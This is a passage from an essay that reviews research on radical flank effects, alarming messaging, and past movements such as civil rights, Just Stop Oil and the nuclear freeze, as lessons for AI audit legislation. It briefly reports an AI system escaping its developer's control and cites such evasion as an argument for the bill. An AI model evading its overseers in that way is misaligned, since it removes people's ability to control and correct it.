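A second indirect effect involved what participants thought other people believed. Those who had read about radical tactics assumed that the moderates were more popular, and participants who assumed this tended to support the moderates more themselves. Once Simpson and colleagues accounted for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. They interpret this as a sign that some of the distaste for the radicals spread to the moderates, but the benefits outweighed it. In other circumstances, the distaste could outweigh the benefits.

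Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, which is encouraging for anyone who needs votes from both parties. But the moderates' gain did not extend to their cause. Radical tactics did not make participants more willing to eat less meat, for example, and they did not reduce support for climate policies. The sponsor of an audit bill needs people to support the bill itself, and warmer feelings towards the organisation that drafted it may not help her much.

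### Attempts to repeat the result

Dasch and colleagues ran their experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published, so the two teams tested the idea independently. Dasch's team included a pair of peaceful groups, a mixed pair, and a pair of violent groups. The violent pair let them test whether radicals lose support when paired with moderates.

In their British study, 485 participants read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the moderates was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the other group was peaceful and 4.12 when it harassed people and injured a security guard. The gain was half a standard deviation, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the radicals was not significantly lower when the other group was moderate than when it was also violent.

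The American study, which had 455 participants and used a campaign against fracking, found the opposite pattern. The moderates' score rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a gain that could be due to chance. The comparison lowered the radicals' score from 2.70 to 1.91.

Prior sympathy may account for some of the difference. Dasch and colleagues measured it with questions about the environment in general, such as whether over-consumption threatens life on Earth. In the American study, the moderates gained about half a point among people with strong environmental views and nothing among those with weak ones. Nearly all the British participants were sympathetic, with only 7% scoring at or below the middle of the scale. But the difference between the two American groups could be due to chance, so this explanation is plausible but weakly supported. If it is right, radicals mainly help moderates with people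 who already share the movement's concerns, and an AI bill would gain enthusiasm but few new supporters.

Dasch and colleagues' data also cast doubt on Simpson and colleagues' explanation that moderates gain support because they look less extreme beside radicals. The British participants rated the moderates as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, and the Americans saw no difference. In both studies, people who supported a group more also identified with it more, but something other than perceived extremity must have made the British participants view the moderates more favorably.

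In *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), Sebastian Kane of Stanford University repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. He had chosen a sample size that could detect an effect as large as the original one. He would have needed about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting the smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues found. His result is therefore a reason to doubt the large British figure, but it provides little evidence about the smaller one. Kane adds that his participants were less conservative than the British sample and that, by chance, one of his two conditions had more graduates.

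*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants learned of a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a control group learned of none of these. The extreme actions also did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, and comparing any two would very probably have revealed a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

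What the moderates say about the radicals may explain part of this disagreement. In *They're going too far*, 1,407 Austrian adults saw a moderate climate group either distance itself from a radical group's actions or endorse them. The radicals raised support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, which is the mechanism Simpson and colleagues proposed. The finding also fits Gupta's condition that moderates must set themselves apart.

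Distance alone does not explain how much the moderates gained. In Dasch and colleagues' American article, readers learned that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics. The British article included no mention of a split, yet the moderates gained more in Britain. Perhaps readers notice an old disagreement less than an open condemnation.

The Austrian result is awkward for many supporters of AI audits, because nobody in that experiment had to disown a belief. These supporters can readily condemn a petrol bomb, but some of them believe that AI could kill everyone, and they can't honestly disown others for saying so. The advocates best placed to benefit from a radical flank that warns of extinction are those who think the warnings are mistaken.

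The experiments of Simpson and colleagues, Dasch and colleagues, and Kane compared about 3,500 people in total. The average gain for moderates, weighted by sample size, was roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Including the French experiment, which had more than twice as many participants, would pull that average towards zero. These results suggest that violent or disruptive radicals give moderates a small boost in some settings and none in others. Moderates did not lose a significant amount of support overall in any of these experiments.

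### What the radicals lose

Older research seems to contradict even that modest conclusion. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as behaviour that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Reading about extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, made participants less supportive of the activists' movements. Participants considered the actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the activists, so they identified with them less.

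Even people on the activists' side reacted this way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event. The researchers also questioned 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take part in extreme protest, and they expected it to increase popular support for their cause. Campaigners' confidence in their message is apparently a poor guide to whether it works, and this applies to AI campaigners of every kind.

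Two of the three researchers, Willer and Feinberg, also worked on the flank experiments. The findings are compatible because the earlier experiments measured support for the movement whose activists behaved badly, while the later ones measured support for a separate, moderate group. In Simpson and colleagues' data, the same participants thought less of the group that threw stones and slightly more of the one that didn't. Identification may explain both effects, since people who are put off by the radicals but care about the issue can identify with the moderates instead, provided they know the moderates exist.

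Studies disagree about whether extreme protest also reduces support for a movement's goals. It did in five of Feinberg and colleagues' six experiments. The French researchers found that it reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and that the drop was larger when the protest was more extreme. But Simpson and colleagues found no such loss, and neither did Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) in *Worth the Risk?*.

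Joly and colleagues gave about 1,700 people in Germany a fictitious news report of a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in the park beside the ministry, in another they blocked traffic in the adjacent street, and in a third they blocked traffic and faced violence. Participants judged the blockades more harshly than the protest in the park, but supported the protesters' demands just as much. The design isolates the effect of obstruction unusually well, but the sample was two-thirds male and recruited through social media and the researchers' own mailing list.

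Views on climate may be too settled for one news report to change them much, although the French result counts against this. According to the Stanford account, an extreme protest is unlikely to shift opinion on a cause that people have long debated in moral terms. Few voters have had decades to form a view on independent audits of AI models. If settled views are harder to change, bad behaviour by AI protesters could damage support for audits more easily than blocked roads damage support for climate policy.

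Extinction warnings differ from protests that block traffic. Feinberg and colleagues found that activists lost support because people judged their behaviour immoral, and a scientist who tells a committee that AI could kill everyone hasn't wronged anyone. But the Stanford account includes inflammatory rhetoric among the behaviour people tend to see as immoral, so a campaigner who calls AI researchers murderers might provoke the same reaction. If a sober warning fails, the more likely reason is that listeners find it implausible, which these experiments did not test.

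### Extreme proposals without a protest

Experiments on policy proposals are closer to the AI case because they involve no protesters. In six survey experiments in the United States, some participants considered only mainstream policies on an issue, while others also saw an extreme one. Adding an extreme proposal, whether liberal or conservative, made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Participants showed no sign of having changed their own positions on the issue, so the mainstream policy gained support because it seemed closer to their views.

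This could change which policy someone prefers. Suppose a voter places AI policies on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 10, the most permissive, and puts herself at 5. She rates mandatory audits a 2 and voluntary standards a 7, so she prefers voluntary standards, which are closer to her view (2 points away rather than 3). Then she hears about a permanent ban on superintelligence. Compared with a ban, audits seem more like a 3.5 to her. She still considers herself a 5, but audits are now only 1.5 points away, so she switches to them.

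Either way, someone at 9 would prefer voluntary standards and someone at 1 would prefer audits. Only people in between can change their minds this way. A sponsor also needs these people most, whereas the sympathisers who responded in Dasch and colleagues' American study mostly supported the movement already.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with Simpson and colleagues' finding that radical demands did not help the moderates. The results may differ because participants were judging different things. A reader can compare two policies on the same issue directly, but a group's demands are only one part of its description, and in Simpson and colleagues' experiments the moderates' demands barely overlapped with the radicals'. If so, the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed could make the audits in the FRONTIER Act look more reasonable to a voter who hears about both.

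Opponents can use the same tactic. A proposal to cancel every state AI law makes a narrower preemption clause look like a compromise. A voter who hears extreme proposals from both sides may end up with the same opinion she started with.

A warning of extinction is not a policy, so voters cannot rank it alongside policies as more or less extreme. It could produce this kind of contrast indirectly, by leading a senator to propose a ban that he would not otherwise have considered. None of the experiments on protest groups or policies shows whether the warning alone would make audits look reasonable or inadequate, because none led participants to believe something frightening and then asked them about a mild rule.

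### From a survey to a vote

The group experiments made it easy for participants to tell the moderates from the radicals, because each group had its own name and a short description. Dasch and colleagues also excluded people who failed questions about what they had just read. This is normal practice, but it removes readers who confuse the two groups, and those readers should associate the groups most strongly.

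Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the timing also favoured contrast, because participants read about the moderates within minutes of reading about the radicals. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and an audit bill in June may remember only that "AI safety people" are extreme. The experiments also didn't include an opponent trying to blur the difference between the groups. Simpson and colleagues expect that politicians or hostile media could shrink the moderates' gain, or even turn it into a loss, by persuading the public that the two groups were closely aligned.

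People often have no moderate group to compare with the radical one. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that people may see only a single report about a single protest, which doesn't mention a moderate group. A viewer who sees a scientist predict the end of humanity on the evening news, but never hears about incident reporting, can't find incident reporting reasonable by comparison. Moderates can benefit from the comparison only if their proposal appears in the same story.

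Bechtoldt and colleagues also object that people don't always do what they say in surveys they will do. They had 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, read a news report about climate activists, and decide whether to give some of the money to a climate charity. People who read a report with a hostile tone gave slightly less on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Effects on real behaviour may be smaller than those on stated support, which were already modest.

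All of these experiments tested members of the public rather than lawmakers. Members of Congress and their staff often know which organisation helped write a bill and which one blocked a road, so they are less likely than voters to confuse the two. Members may still avoid both organisations if they expect their voters to confuse them or an opponent to run an advertisement that conflates them.

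## Evidence from past movements

Studies of real movements can follow donations, votes and laws for years, though other events of the time may explain whatever changed.

### Money and votes in the civil rights era

Herbert Haines collected figures on outside donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, and ranked the organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) were at the moderate end, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee was at the radical end. If radicals were driving white supporters away, as many people believed, donations to the moderates should have fallen as the radicals became more prominent.

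*Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022) reports Haines's finding that outside funding for civil rights groups grew to roughly five to seven times its earlier level, mostly through gifts from white elites, and that moderates got more of the new money than radicals did. Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which passed during a racial crisis and granted things the NAACP and the Urban League had long requested.

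Haines's figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the outside income figures. He had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although his argument relies on white Americans' fear of them. In the same years, television showed police attacking peaceful marchers, which could have prompted donations even without radicals. Some donors would have chosen moderates anyway. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes the Ford Foundation of the late 1960s as preferring established organisations, with its largest grants going to the Urban League and the NAACP.

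Chenoweth and Schock object that money is only a means. Donations pay for lawyers and lobbyists, but a richer organisation can still lose.

The political scientist Omar Wasow compared how counties voted in presidential elections from 1964 to 1972, depending on whether a Black-led protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. He used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights because the Democrats were by then the party of that cause. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points.

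Violence might have broken out in places that were already turning to the right, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate its effect on the vote. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, so that week's weather made unrest less likely in some counties than in others, somewhat at random. In mostly white counties, the unrest that dry weather allowed lowered the Democratic vote share in November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain earlier or later in the month made no difference to the vote, as one would expect if the unrest, rather than the weather itself, changed votes.

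A direct comparison of counties near the protests with counties far from them gives a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Ryan Enos, another researcher in Wasow's field, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, also warns against applying the result to the present, because racial tension was near its peak at the time and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

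Wasow's polling data suggest why peaceful and violent protests had opposite effects. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, when most protest was peaceful. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder. Both kinds of protest drew attention, but only peaceful protest drew it to the protesters' grievance.

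### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in multiple countries from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns that took place while an armed group was fighting in the same country, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the other 58.

The groups are so small that a 14-point gap between them could easily be chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 5, so they could reflect a large harm but probably not a large benefit. Campaigns whose armed flank came from inside the movement did worst, at 41%.

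Chenoweth and Schock also found that, after adjusting for country size, campaigns with armed flanks drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without. Bigger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may hurt a campaign by reducing participation. But it could also be that people take up arms because the peaceful campaign is failing to attract supporters.

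Overthrowing a dictator has little in common with passing an audit bill, but a study that Chenoweth and Schock cite offers a somewhat closer comparison. William Gamson drew 53 American protest groups at random from the years 1800 to 1945 and found that having a more militant organisation alongside did not improve a less militant one's chances. Researchers who study a single famous movement tend to find that radicals helped, but most of the few who have compared many movements have not found this.

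### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, knew the dates in advance. Just before the campaign, it had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,741 people about Just Stop Oil, climate policy and a more moderate group, Friends of the Earth. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again just after the campaign. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024.

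Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The second finding is better evidence, since the overall rise alone proves little: the United Nations climate conference COP27 took place in the same fortnight and could have raised support for every climate group.

The effect is small, however. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each additional point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. The product is about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total 0.06-point rise in support. The protests may not have caused even that third. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the motorway protests and COP27. The questionnaire also asked about the two groups together, which makes people more likely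 to compare them.

Support for climate policies also rose, but the survey provides no evidence that Just Stop Oil caused the rise. People who became more aware of the group moved very slightly against the policies relative to everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation. Awareness of the group was associated with more support for the policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less among those who didn't. This pattern was clear in people's overall attitudes but not in how those attitudes changed over the fortnight. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was therefore linked to a small gain for the moderate organisation but no measurable gain for its policies. Simpson and colleagues found the same in their experiments.

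Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examined the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil made a narrow demand, an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal projects. The number of British newspaper articles that mentioned oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a similar surge in articles about Just Stop Oil. The protests probably contributed to the rise, but the two main parties were by then fighting over the licences, and their dispute would have made news without the protests.

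In the months when Just Stop Oil got the most coverage, reporters wrote about the protesters rather than oil. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. By June 2023, only 2 of 34 did, and the *Guardian* was one of the papers more sympathetic to the group. Berglund and colleagues then asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil. They found that 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted.

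Ministers tried to turn Just Stop Oil's unpopularity against the moderate Labour Party, which had promised to end new oil and gas licences. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023 the public went from leaning towards a ban on new licences to leaning against one, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift more to the government's arguments about energy security than to the protests, since so few people knew what the protesters were asking for. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again, so if the attack on Labour did create an association effect, it was temporary.

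### Fossil fuel divestment

Unlike Just Stop Oil, which combined a moderate demand with radical tactics, people who warn of extinction usually make radical demands and use moderate tactics. The American writer Bill McKibben did the same. In a 2012 article he called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One to the survival of our planetary civilization", and his organisation, 350.org, then urged universities to sell their shares in it. Students petitioned and lobbied for a radical position, that an entire industry that operated legally had to disappear, at a time when other campaigners wanted limits on emissions from the whole economy.

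Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied what this did to the wider debate. They write in The Conversation that they used text-analysis software on about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 to map which people and issues appeared together. An issue counts as central if it often appears alongside other central issues, so a carbon tax can become more central by appearing in more articles or alongside more central issues.

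*The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) describes how researchers studied the climate debate in three steps. They first traced mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment. Next they looked for the point at which people began to discuss divestment without mentioning McKibben or 350.org. Finally they checked how the positions of other issues in the debate had changed. Until mid-2012 divestment was on the edge of the debate, and conservative ideas were about as central as liberal ones such as a carbon tax. Over the following months divestment and the liberal ideas both rose to dominate the debate. They became less central for part of 2014 and 2015 but stayed above where they had started. The centrality of liberal issues rose by 97% on average and that of a carbon tax by 134%, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*.

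Schifeling and Hoffman think translation made the difference. Financial journalists and investors turned "leave it in the ground" into a question about "stranded assets", meaning reserves that companies have paid for but may never be able to sell. *The Economist* and the governor of the Bank of England could discuss that without calling anybody an enemy. Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything* (2014), which blamed capitalism itself, had far less effect on the map. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest business readers had no comparable way to restate her argument in their own terms.

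The main weakness is that there is no comparison case, and other events in those months could have contributed to the change. Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, and in June 2013 President Obama announced a plan to cut what he called carbon pollution. Severe weather and carbon pollution are two of the three issues that the university names as having moved towards the centre, and both would probably have done so without McKibben's writing. The third, the carbon tax, is harder to attribute to other events, though Obama's re-election may have encouraged journalists to write about what he could do next.

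A central issue isn't necessarily popular, since an editorial attacking a carbon tax also makes the tax more central. Congress did not pass such a tax in those years. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because one of the two parties rejected any climate policy, so even mild measures counted as liberal.

For AI, this makes it more plausible that an extreme position can draw journalists' attention to moderate proposals, even though the experiments found that a radical demand did almost nothing to make the moderates more popular. It also suggests asking whether officials can restate a warning in the language they already use. They can fairly easily restate the claim that AI may kill everyone as "a model that evades its developer's control", which is close to the wording of the FRONTIER Act. The claim that nobody should ever build superintelligence is harder to turn into a reporting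 duty.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is an even closer parallel, because it combined warnings of annihilation with a limited request. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, without requiring either side to give up the warheads it already had. Doctors toured the country describing what one bomb would do to the city they were speaking in, and Jonathan Schell argued in his bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a nuclear war could end the human species.

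The same people often gave the warning and requested the nuclear freeze, so the freeze is better evidence of how framing a request with a warning affects its support than of how radicals affect support for moderates. The request was also less moderate than it sounds, because it would have stopped all further development, though it left existing arsenals alone. Its nearest equivalent in AI policy is a pause rather than an audit.

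The nuclear freeze campaign was very successful at winning public support and attention. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. That November voters in eight of nine states approved measures calling for a freeze, and national polls regularly found about 70% in favour. Nate Soares's worry that a mild request makes a dire warning hard to believe does not seem to have applied, perhaps because Americans had already seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and did not need persuading that the danger was real.

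The nuclear freeze movement had limited success in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Amendments had weakened the second resolution, and it was nonbinding, so members could respond to frightened voters without giving up any weapons. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with the help of some members who had just voted for the freeze. The Senate rejected the freeze, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, carried 49 states in 1984.

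Because the campaign produced no law, historians look for its influence on Reagan's diplomacy. His administration was in no hurry to negotiate when it took office in 1981. In April 1982 Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in May he proposed talks on long-range weapons. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives public pressure much of the credit for that change and for the agreements that followed. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who studied protest and arms talks under several presidents, also concluded that activism made the US government more willing to negotiate.

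Others give most of the credit to Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The decade's major arms treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, was signed in 1987, when the freeze campaign had largely faded. Reagan had first proposed getting rid of those missiles in November 1981, before the campaign peaked, when he was under pressure from protesters and allied governments in Western Europe.

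The evidence that the freeze campaign had an effect is strongest for the tone and timing of the 1982 talks, when officials were openly worried about the campaign and little else had changed in Moscow. The evidence that it affected the treaty is much weaker. For supporters of AI legislation, the precedent is mixed. The warnings coincided with enormous public support and probably brought negotiations forward, but the freeze itself never became policy.

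### Moderates, radicals and lawmakers in Texas

Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch studied the women's movement in Texas, whose moderates needed to win over politicians. According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary of the study, open conflict inside the movement helped the moderates because it let them publicly distance themselves from the radicals and so get a hearing from political elites. The moderates then achieved some of their goals.

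This fits the Austrian experiment on distancing and extends the idea from voters to legislators. But the evidence comes from one movement in one state, and the moderates who were willing to quarrel with radicals may have had the best political connections to begin with.

Research on the American anti-abortion movement is more relevant to extinction warnings because it distinguishes the effects of rhetoric from those of violence. According to Chenoweth and Schock, Deana Rohlinger found that moderate organisations may benefit when more rigid ones use more extreme rhetoric. But once the rigid organisations turn to violence, the moderates have to distance themselves or suffer for it.

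### Protest and violence against AI companies

AI activism also has a small radical flank in the usual, tactical sense. In 2025 members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested some of them. That September protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was far more serious.

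The flank studies described above all concern other causes, so we can only infer from them how these events affect groups that want audits or incident reports. Measuring that effect would be hard. Social Change Lab could survey people before the motorway protests because it knew the dates, but researchers get no advance notice of a firebombing. A pollster who happened to ask about AI rules in March 2026 could repeat the questions and compare the answers, though other AI news in between could also explain any change.

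A researcher studying whether radicals help moderates in AI safety would need to ask the public about a moderate group they recognise. Friends of the Earth is famous in Britain, but few Americans could name an organisation that drafts AI audit rules. Social Change Lab suspects that radicals help moderates most in large movements where the public can easily tell the two apart, and AI safety is not yet such a movement.

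The FRONTIER Act offers a little evidence of the attack's effect on policy. It was introduced three months after the attack with sponsors from both parties, and Altman's company later endorsed its audits, so the attack evidently did not make AI oversight politically untouchable. The attack may have deterred other potential sponsors, but no record would show that. There is also little reason to think it helped the bill, because an AI system escaped the week the bill was introduced, which gave the sponsors a better argument.

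More violence could do harm that would not show up in levels of support for moderates. According to a Waging Nonviolence article that otherwise defends radical tactics, disruptive climate protests in Britain led to a law with heavier penalties for peaceful protesters too. If attacks on AI companies became common, legislators might spend their time protecting executives and data centres, and their hearings would be about the attackers.

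## What alarming messages do on climate and health

An advocate must decide how alarming to make her own message even when no radical group is working alongside her. Most experiments on this question concern health advice or climate change.

### How researchers measure a framing effect

In a survey experiment on framing, each group of respondents reads a different reason for the same policy. The framing effect is the difference in average support between the groups.

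One way to picture the effect is to treat an opinion as a weighted average. Suppose a voter would give an audit bill 80 points out of 100 if she thought only about safety, and 40 if she thought only about its cost to American companies. (The numbers are illustrative.) If she gives the two equal weight, her support is 60. A text about safety might lead her to give safety three-quarters of the weight, so that her support becomes

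0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70.

A text about cost would shift the weights the other way and lower her support to 50. An experiment comparing the two texts would show a framing effect of 20 points. But if she read both, the weights would return to a half each and her support to 60, as if she had read neither.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested competing frames on adults and college students, using the issues of limits to urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that a frame's effect depended more on its quality than on how often people encountered it, and that competition altered the effects without eliminating them. Equally persuasive frames tend to cancel out, while a persuasive frame keeps much of its effect against a weak one. Repeating an extinction warning will therefore achieve little if listeners find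 it far-fetched. An opponent with a good argument about cost could also remove much of the gain measured in a one-sided experiment.

People may also learn something new from a warning, which this calculation leaves out. A voter who learns that an AI model has evaded its developer's control may rate the bill at 90 on safety grounds instead of 80, and an argument about cost would not undo that increase.

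### Fear and a remedy

A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to do something about it. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, including smoking, HIV and cancer.

People who received the more frightening message moved towards its advice by 0.29 standard deviations on average, across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In an evenly split public, a shift of that size would win over about 11 people in 100. The results varied a great deal between studies, but Tannenbaum's team found no kind of message or audience for which fear reliably backfired. The effect was larger in some conditions than in others:

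| Message or audience | Average effect (standard deviations) | People won over per 100, if evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people what they can do or that it will work | 0.43 | 17 |
| Does not | 0.21 | 8 |
| Asks for a single act | 0.43 | 17 |
| Asks for repeated acts | 0.21 | 8 |
| University students | 0.34 | 13 |
| General public | 0.14 | 6 |

The statements in the first row, which psychologists call *efficacy statements*, assure people that they can do what the message asks or that doing it will protect them. An HIV campaign might explain that condoms are easy to use and greatly reduce the risk of infection. The doubled effect comes largely from comparing different studies, so messages with efficacy statements may also have been better in other ways.

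*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), an earlier review with stricter criteria, included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, but only when efficacy was high. The two reviews differ on whether a frightening message without a remedy has a weak effect or none, but both found that including a remedy helps.

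Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effectiveness between moderately and highly frightening messages in the 21 samples that included both, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Mentioning death also made no detectable difference. If this holds for AI, an advocate gains little by warning of human extinction instead of a bioweapon attack, which is already frightening enough.

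These averages probably overstate how well fear appeals would work in politics. The researchers compared a frightening message with a milder one or, where they could, with no message, so the figures don't show that fear works better than a good argument of another kind. The participants had an average age of 23, and the effect on the general public was about half the overall average, although the difference between students and the public could be due to chance. Behaviour is also harder to change than attitudes. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

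### Dire climate messages and disbelief

The best-known evidence that alarm backfires comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who later worked on the radical flank experiments. They proposed that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly. A message about innocent people suffering catastrophe contradicts that belief, and the easiest way to protect the belief is to doubt the message.

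In the first experiment, researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students then read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Strong believers in a just world became more sceptical after reading the apocalyptic ending. The second experiment had only 45 participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to get them thinking about a just world, and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message.

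An experiment with 45 people split into two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Results from samples this small often fail to replicate. The first experiment also changed two things at once, since one article predicted doom and offered no solutions, while the other discussed only solutions. It therefore cannot show how people react to both together, which is what an advocate presents when she warns of extinction and then asks for a vote on a bill.

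### Replacing the reason for a policy

Many campaigners responded to findings like these by arguing for climate policy on other grounds. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this approach in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read that cutting emissions would reduce climate risks, create green jobs and innovation, build better communities or improve public health. The choice of reason made no consistent difference to their support for climate policy or their willingness to act themselves. It didn't help with climate sceptics either, though some earlier research had suggested that new reasons would work best on them.

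If the readers were divided about equally, roughly 200 people read each text in each experiment, so the researchers could have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Still, their explanation fits the theory of competing frames. Most participants had already heard years of argument about climate change, and one more paragraph was unlikely to change the weight they gave to jobs or health. Bernauer and McGrath recommended that policymakers keep climate risk as the main justification, because new ones would use up money and attention for an uncertain gain.

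They also found that a considerable share of people who did not consider climate change a serious problem still supported government action on it. An AI bill might likewise win votes from people who reject the warning its sponsor believes.

### A doom message in 63 countries

By far the largest test covers several outcomes at once. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tried eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven was a doom message with pictures. It told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Its effects depended on the outcome:

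- Belief in the seriousness of climate change did not detectably rise on either the political left or the right.
- Support for climate policies did not rise overall, and it fell among people who had been sceptical or only moderately convinced.
- Willingness to share a climate fact on social media rose by 12.1%, the largest gain from any of the eleven, and it rose even among sceptics.
- Participants planted fewer trees, which they could do by searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular digits. The researchers paid for one tree per page.

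The fall in tree planting is the hardest of these results to interpret. The task came last, and the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of time. But some interventions still reduced planting after adjustment for this by the researchers, who suggest that vivid depictions of the consequences may have made planting a single tree seem futile. That would be a form of the fatalism that worries some AI campaigners.

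Of the four outcomes, sharing is the closest to salience. But participants were sharing a fact about eating less meat and dairy, and people might be less willing to share a request to support a bill.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) divided most of the same participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country. The doom message lowered policy support in the conservative half and widened the gap between the two halves by just under two points on a 100-point scale. With eleven interventions tested, there was roughly a three-in-ten chance that at least one would show such a result by luck. The finding is weak evidence that alarming messages polarise people, but it is a reason to be cautious about using them when a legislature is closely divided.

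Three of the interventions raised belief and policy support in both halves. One gave examples of successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer, as evidence that political effort pays off. Another had people write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. The third warned of super hurricanes, gigantic wildfires and extreme shortages of food and water, then asked people to write a letter from their future selves about what they should do now. This third intervention came closest to pairing alarm with a remedy, and it still raised belief and support, though the writing exercise may have produced the gain. The gains were also small. Even the letter to a child, the most effective of the eleven interventions, raised policy support by only 2.6 points out of 100.

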